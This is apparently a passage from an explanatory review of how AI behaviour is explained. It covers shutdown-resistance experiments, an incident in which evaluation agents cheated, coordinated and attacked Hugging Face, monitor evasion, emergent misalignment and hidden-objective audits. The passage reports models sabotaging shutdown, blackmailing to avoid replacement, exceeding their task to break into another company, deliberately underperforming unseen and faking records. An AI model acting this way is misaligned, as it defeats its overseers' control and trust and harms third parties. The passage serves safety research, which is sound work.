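- The generalizing predictor treats every mix of colours as possible. If there are m colours and k of the first n balls were red, it gives red a probability of (k + 1)/(n + m).

Suppose there are two colours and two training urns, one 90% red and the other 10% red. After three red balls, the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of about 90% and the generalizing predictor gives it 80%. If the balls came from a training urn, the memorizing predictor's figure is better. But suppose the balls come from a new urn, and 60 of the first 100 are red. The memorizing predictor then puts almost all its probability on the 90% urn and still gives red 90%, while the generalizing predictor gives it 61/102, or about 60%.

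Wurgaft and colleagues found that their networks behaved like the memorizing predictor when trained on few urns and like the generalizing one when trained on many. With intermediate numbers, the networks generalized first and memorized later. Memorizing gives better predictions on the training urns from the start, so it isn't obvious why a network would ever generalize.

Their explanation is that training balances accuracy against simplicity. The generalizing predictor is simpler, since it doesn't need a list of urns, so a network starts out favouring it. As training continues, evidence builds up that memorizing predicts the training data better. They treat the network's output as a mixture:

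output = p × (memorizing prediction) + (1 − p) × (generalizing prediction)  
log(p/(1 − p)) = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − C

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memorizing predictor does on the training data, and C is the penalty for its greater complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and raising the compressed size to a power β. The penalty therefore grows with the number of urns. They fitted only three numbers, α, β and γ, to the networks' outputs across all the checkpoints from 11 training runs.

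The result predicted the networks' outputs very well, including under conditions they had not used for fitting. The rank correlation averaged 0.97 for the urns, and the predictions did about as well in a setting where the network has to fit a line to points. The formula also says when a network should switch to memorizing, namely when the two terms are equal:

N* = (C/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling C/ΔL would quadruple the time before the switch. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore expected that time to grow faster than the number of urns. It did, although the last two switches they observed didn't match the prediction because the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than expected.

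The best-known mechanistic account of in-context learning uses induction heads, the parts of a transformer's attention that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. If a text contains "Juana Ortiz", a second "Juana" makes "Ortiz" more likely. This account explains how a network copies a pattern from its prompt, and it implies that disabling those heads should damage the copying. The formula for the urns has no such implication, because it doesn't refer to any part of the network. But nobody could predict from a list of the heads in a network today that the network is about to stop generalizing.

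The rational account can still narrow the search for a mechanism. The order of the balls carries no information, so the ball that followed the last red one is a poor guide to the next ball. An attention head that attended equally to all the earlier balls could supply the proportions that the generalizing predictor needs. Other mechanisms could do this too, and only interventions inside the network would show which one the network uses.

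*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a reason to be careful about extending the formula. In the task it describes, in-context learning also appeared and then faded, but the network ended up with a strategy that combined the context with information stored in its weights. The strategies competed but also helped each other develop. The urn formula contains only two strategies, and anything that favours one counts against the other. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suit two predictors unusually well, and that they modelled the networks' behaviour only on sequences like those in training.

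### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. A natural question is whether the model was trying to survive.

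Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, offered a less dramatic explanation. The model had two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and nobody had made clear which came first. They built a similar environment for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed the instructions or the timing, and ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
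|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the problems are finished | 100% |

In the last three versions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

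The 7% makes Gemini look worse than it was, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted everything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure. A model that tried to submit its answers early or save its work failed, as did one that tampered with the shutdown script. More importantly, compliance rose to 100% when they changed the instructions, and stayed there when the model stood to lose more. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted shutdown when it learned that it was about to be wiped.

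This is good evidence that unclear instructions caused most of the resistance, but the comparison between 84% and 100% doesn't fully isolate the effect of settling which instruction took priority. The clearer instructions also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Explaining how to comply may therefore account for some of the improvement. And a model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that resistance might reappear with more runs or in a modified environment.

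Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, including a version in its post *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* that gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own environment, it worked less well than theirs, which they took as further evidence that small changes in wording matter a great deal. It also makes "the instructions were ambiguous" a rather loose explanation unless someone can say beforehand which wordings will be ambiguous to a model.

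Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The clarity and strength of the instructions again affected how often models resisted shutdown, but the rate also varied a lot between models. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. One would expect an instruction there to carry more weight, so ambiguity doesn't obviously explain this result.

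The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest, since Palisade's researchers also think that much of the resistance came from something like a drive to complete the task. A reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post raised a sharper objection, arguing that the model had worked out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, and had given more weight to explicit instructions when it got them. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so the same reasoning could lead a more capable model to resist in many other situations, and nobody can write an instruction for each of them. One of the post's authors replied that a goal from the prompt is much less dangerous than one a model carries from task to task, because the prompt can also set limits on it.

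Both explanations fit the numbers in the table, but they answer different questions. The wording of the instructions explains why Gemini complied in 84% of runs with one prompt and 7% with another, but not why a model that was unsure what to do tried to rename the shutdown script when it could have stopped to ask. To explain that, we have to mention that the shutdown would have kept the model from finishing its task.

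In an Anthropic experiment, most models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, although nobody had given them a goal and their replacement was supposed to have the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including bad reasoning and distrust of the scenario. Conflicting instructions explain this case much less well.

### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one of Redwood Research tried to find out why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

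ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. While looking for ways to cheat, agents with impossible tasks found that they could leave each other messages. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag in the wrong way. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

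No such scorer existed. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks. An observer who knew only the agents' goal and the real rules would have expected them to do that. Their false belief in the scorer explains why they attacked another company instead.

The evidence for this account consists of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. Some of this evidence doesn't depend on that reasoning being accurate. Stolen answers would have been little use to agents that could already calculate their flags and believed their tasks were impossible. One of the main coordinators also seemed to lose interest in the attack when others found no connection between Hugging Face and the programs in the test, though its transcript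 ends soon afterwards and it may just have run out of time.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, too little time to read everything, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. METR can't rule out that they sometimes lied. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked records of commands, although the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI could redact the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* calls the terms of access extremely restrictive.

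A more basic limitation is that the investigators couldn't run the main model themselves. Unlike Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who could change one sentence and see what Gemini did next, METR couldn't check whether agents that had learned the truth about the scorer would have left Hugging Face alone. Its account of the motive fits the record well, but nobody has tested it by changing the supposed cause.

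The agents' wish to pass their own tests also doesn't explain everything they did. Some took down the program they were supposed to break into, or ended their own runs, to gather information for the others. One agent gave "continuity and fairness" as reasons for such a sacrifice before agreeing to it. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task but wrote that it would help their peers. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain this, but the investigation didn't cover training. A motive that nearly all the agents shared also doesn't explain why one agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it.

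### Starting with the simplest method

Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated shutdown resistance by reading and rewriting text, although their team at Google DeepMind studies the insides of networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, trying the simplest methods first, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did, and designing more complicated ones only after those have failed. It calls this "method minimalism".

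Some of their simple methods, such as prompting and reading a model's reasoning, are behavioural, while others use the model's activations. Probing trains a small classifier to detect some property from the activations, and steering adds a fixed pattern to them to push the model's behaviour in some direction. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is in a test, where simple steering worked better than more complex techniques. These methods are simple because they take little work, whatever the level of explanation they lead to.

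The best argument for this order is that it shows whether the complicated method was necessary. If researchers had started on the shutdown problem by searching Gemini's activations for something that looked like a survival drive, they might well have found a candidate and could easily have missed that a clearer prompt makes the behaviour disappear.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that research on a model's internals takes more resources than prompting but has to beat it on the same metric. The work that survives will be whatever raised the score, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change.

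These are fair objections to using such scores to decide which research deserves support. They are less persuasive against trying the simple explanation of a particular behaviour first. The risk there is stopping too soon. For example, someone who tested the rival distance network only on non-negative numbers would see no reason to look further. Method minimalism therefore needs test cases in which the simple account could fail, and people who already believe that account may not think of them.

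### When written reasoning is a good guide

These accounts depend to different degrees on what a model writes about its own reasoning. The explanations of GPT-4's errors and of the urns don't use it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used it to find a hypothesis, but the compliance rates would be just as good evidence if Gemini had written nothing. METR relied on it most because it had no experiment.

All of them also assume that a model will keep behaving as it has so far, which is questionable when its reasoning raises the possibility of a test. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply with the original instructions, its reasoning considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. There were fewer failures when Gemini was instructed in advance to allow shutdown, but 89% of them included this reasoning. A model that treats a shutdown as a puzzle may act differently when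 it treats the shutdown as real, and the experiment can't show how.

Researchers have known for some time that written reasoning might become less useful for monitoring AI. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that this monitoring worked less well for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what its reasoning contained. Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

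When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Because OpenAI asked for evasion in most of these tests, the results show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

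Even so, the findings weaken the inference that a model lacks a motive because its reasoning doesn't mention one. That absence is weaker evidence when the model writes down fewer of its motives, so an investigator who found no bad motive in Astra's reasoning would have learned less than one who found none in Sol's. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading what a model writes.

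## When internal evidence changes the explanation of behaviour

A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong even when there is nothing to conceal. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computation and found a different method.

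### Two paths to 95

One path in the traced computation estimates the sum. Features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

Claude's description was partly right, since the model has memorized that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But the tens digit seems to come from the estimate instead of a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a different process. As in Baetu's examples from genetics, the finer details show that the coarser explanation is wrong.

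Both methods give 95, so we can't tell them apart by correct answers, but we can with a well-chosen intervention. The feature for 6 + 9 also appeared in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model seemed to add 36 to 1959 to predict the year 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature therefore helps to set the last digit. But the schoolbook method would also give 1998, because 9 + 9 carries a 1 just as 6 + 9 does. A better test would insert the feature for 1 + 2 into the original sum. The schoolbook method would then give 83, because there is nothing to carry, whereas the other method would give 93, the number closest to 92 that ends in 3.

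There is already some evidence against carrying. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the last digit of either number, the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly active. That is hard to explain if the model needs a carry from the ones to compute the tens.

### How the tracing works and what it misses

The tracing has four main steps:

1. Train a substitute for the model's neurons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it had 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of them have a recognizable meaning.
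2. Run the substitute on one prompt. Wherever it differs from the real model, add an error term that makes up the difference. Copy the attention from the real model.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is an attribution graph. The researchers remove its weakest connections and group features with related meanings by hand.
4. Suppress or replace some of the features in the real model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

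Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Nobody can interpret the error terms. Because the graphs use attention copied from the model, they can't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude had to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and the prompt mentioned that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value that would make the answer 4. The graph shows the model working backwards from the 4, but not why it used the hint at all. When the researchers changed the hint, Claude's written working consistently ended at the new number. This test needs no access to the model's internals, and by itself it is good evidence that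 the hint determined the answer.

For other prompts, researchers learn more by changing features inside the model. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that the state is Texas, or it could have memorized the whole sentence. When researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, much as in an interchange intervention, it answered "Sacramento". So the model uses the intermediate step, but the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which means each account is true of part of the computation.

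These cases suggest that internal detail changes an explanation most when two accounts agree on the observed behaviour but differ on new inputs or under intervention.

### Insecure code and a toxic persona

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. A natural explanation is that the training made the model adopt a villain's persona.

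Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model that had learned to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, steered the model with each one, and identified the ten with the most control over misalignment.

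The most powerful of the ten features is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from those of misaligned models reduced such answers. In their main comparison, the change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

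This may explain no more than the statement that the model adopted a persona. Some misaligned models had already mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Behavioural evidence also suggests that the insecure-code model's bad answers in different subjects had a common source, since its misalignment score fell to 0.5% when Wang and colleagues trained it briefly on correct health advice. Their explanation of why the persona appears is also coarse. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and imitating a bad one makes the bad answers in the new training data more probable.

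When the question is why narrow training has such broad effects, the feature is mainly evidence for the persona account. "The model adopted a persona" could have been just a summary of the model's answers, but steering shows that something inside the model influences them. Sober's distinction between reasons to accept an account and what the account explains applies here.

The features explain more about why misaligned models differ from one another. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce falsehoods. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and also had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction. No model's mix of bad behaviours matched the mix produced by a single feature, so attributing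 the behaviour to "a persona" hides differences between models. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features produce particular behaviours.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. They suggest using such features as an early warning. But each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment doesn't show that the feature becomes more active before misaligned answers appear in the same model. The rise at 5% could also count as a false alarm, since that model's answers were still fine. A better example is a model they trained to cheat on coding tasks. It also scored 0% for misalignment and had a more active toxic persona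 feature, but it was more deceptive in other tests.

### Rivals to the persona account

Steering shows that a feature can produce harmful answers, but not that fine-tuning produced them through that feature. Removing the feature from a misaligned model tests this more directly. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports such a test on the open model Qwen2.5 after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Removing the model's persona direction, a pattern of activations similar to a feature, reduced broad misalignment from about 21% to about 10%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. The persona direction therefore contributes to the misalignment in this model, but about half of the misalignment remained without it.

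Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and steering with a single one produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. But they concluded that a document's subject isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the responses or phrasing typical of language models also plays an important part. The persona account alone gives no reason to expect structure or phrasing to matter.

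Other explanations don't need a persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one in which training that strengthens some features also strengthens their neighbours, which are neighbours because they often occurred together in the pretraining text. Nobody has measured this spillover directly, but the steering results can't rule it out, because adding or subtracting a feature would have the same effect if the feature had grown stronger through spillover.

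Fine-tuning might instead damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish this damage from a simple shift towards a bad character. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in various roles as it did before. If the assistant still became harmful while the roles stayed distinct, that would show that a shift can occur without the damage. As in the addition case, both accounts fit the behaviour observed so far, in this case the harmful answers, and only a new intervention would distinguish them.

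### A model with a hidden goal

Researchers can also give a model a hidden goal and test whether others can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and not to disclose them. The model began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. For example, it often followed a poem with an unrequested rhyme about the poem.

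According to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, three of the four teams that didn't know the goal in advance found it. Anyone who could search the training documents could read about the biases there without looking at activations, so the result doesn't separate the value of internal tools from the value of training data.

Internal tools can recover some of the same information. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model that was active in ordinary text almost only at mentions of the fictional study or its biases. When they formatted 100 short questions and statements as conversations with an assistant, the feature was active in all 100. Without that format, it was active in one. The feature therefore pointed to the subject of the documents. It also showed that the model was using their content whenever it acted as an assistant, which reading the documents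 could not reveal.

Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to about 12%. The features explained less of the model's answer when it was asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. It said "chocolate", reflecting one of the reward-model biases it had been trained to exploit. An auditor with the training data would know that training had rewarded chocolate directly, but not whether the model now suggested it out of habit or to score well with reward models. As with the t-allele in mice, the outcome alone didn't show which process had produced it. In the attribution graph, most of the support for "chocolate" bypassed the features for reward-model biases. Suppressing those features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so both explanations were partly right.

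### Comparing tools on 56 models

A game with one model and four teams can't show which tools work best in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and was then trained in one of two ways not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

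With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were behavioural:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue raw text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

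The five internal tools raised the agent's average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

One hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one of the models that had it, an agent using ordinary chat found it in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found it in 8, because features about regulation prompted it to ask about the subject. But with either of two behavioural tools, it found it in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No internal tool helped the agent discover this, but having the model write users' messages did, because the model invented users who said they worked there.

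Both kinds of tool seem to owe much of their success to recovering the model's training data. Having the model continue raw text worked in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

The results in the table also depend partly on how well people had packaged each tool. The three behavioural tools relied on a second model to write many varied prompts, and without it they did no better than chat. The agent also sometimes failed to use good internal evidence. With one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder's output pointed to programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

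### Models that explain themselves falsely

If a model's answers already give its behaviour away, a test can't show what internal access adds. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, dealt with this by controlling what models said about themselves. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain the true rule, a third learned a false explanation, and a third learned none. Another AI then saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without extra information, and predicted the rest:

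| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a model explained itself truthfully, asking it was the best method. Otherwise, the best was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact in the input contributes to the decision. Its scores depended strongly on whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule, while the scores that Zhong and colleagues took from sparse autoencoders hardly depended on this. The circuit tracing resembled the method that had worked for addition but gave no reliable benefit here.

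These results fit the proposed pattern well. Three decisions are consistent with far more possible rules than ten are. With only three decisions and no true explanation available, relevance patching led by about ten percentage points, and its lead shrank as the number of decisions grew. Internal evidence therefore helped most when the observed behaviour fitted many rules.

But a program with no internal access did nearly as well as relevance patching. It assumed that the rule was a short series of yes-or-no tests, and it correctly predicted 77.1% of decisions for models with no explanation and 78.5% for those with a false one. Guessing the right kind of rule can therefore give some of the benefit of looking inside, but an auditor of a real model usually has much less idea of what kind of rule to expect.

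### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Researchers had put the behaviours into all these models. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked at odd behaviour that occurred naturally. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 read a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, in one version saying that it ran from 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" had misled it. When the investigators renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma got the range wrong in only 1 of 30 attempts.

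Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases. For each one, they gave another AI the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that translate activations into words or labelled features didn't improve the predictions. This was true for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

This is a problem for the proposed pattern. The tools didn't help to choose between "Gemma was misled by the names" and "Gemma can't follow the arithmetic", which both fit the original mistake but predict different responses to the edited prompt. This seems to be because the tools report what is present but not what depends on what. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly stated the causal link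 in only 0.6% of cases. An implanted behaviour is easier to find because it often shows up as a concept that the prompt doesn't contain.

Internal tools might still suggest explanations that nobody would otherwise think of, but in all four published examples that Karvonen and colleagues checked, an AI could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. But a plausible guess still needs a test, and the comparison didn't measure how much time the tools save in finding an explanation.

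The study is also relevant to Claude's description of how it adds numbers. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data to predict how edits would change a model's behaviour. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. The researchers found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour, though earlier studies disagree about this.

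The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The negative result is therefore not evidence against interventions like the one that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento". It also covers only cases that someone could settle by editing the prompt, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did in the shutdown dispute. Editing the prompt helps much less when the question is whether a model behaved well because it had recognized a test but hadn't written that it had. Anthropic has used internal tools for such questions, mostly with warnings about how far to trust the results, since nobody has an independent way to check them.
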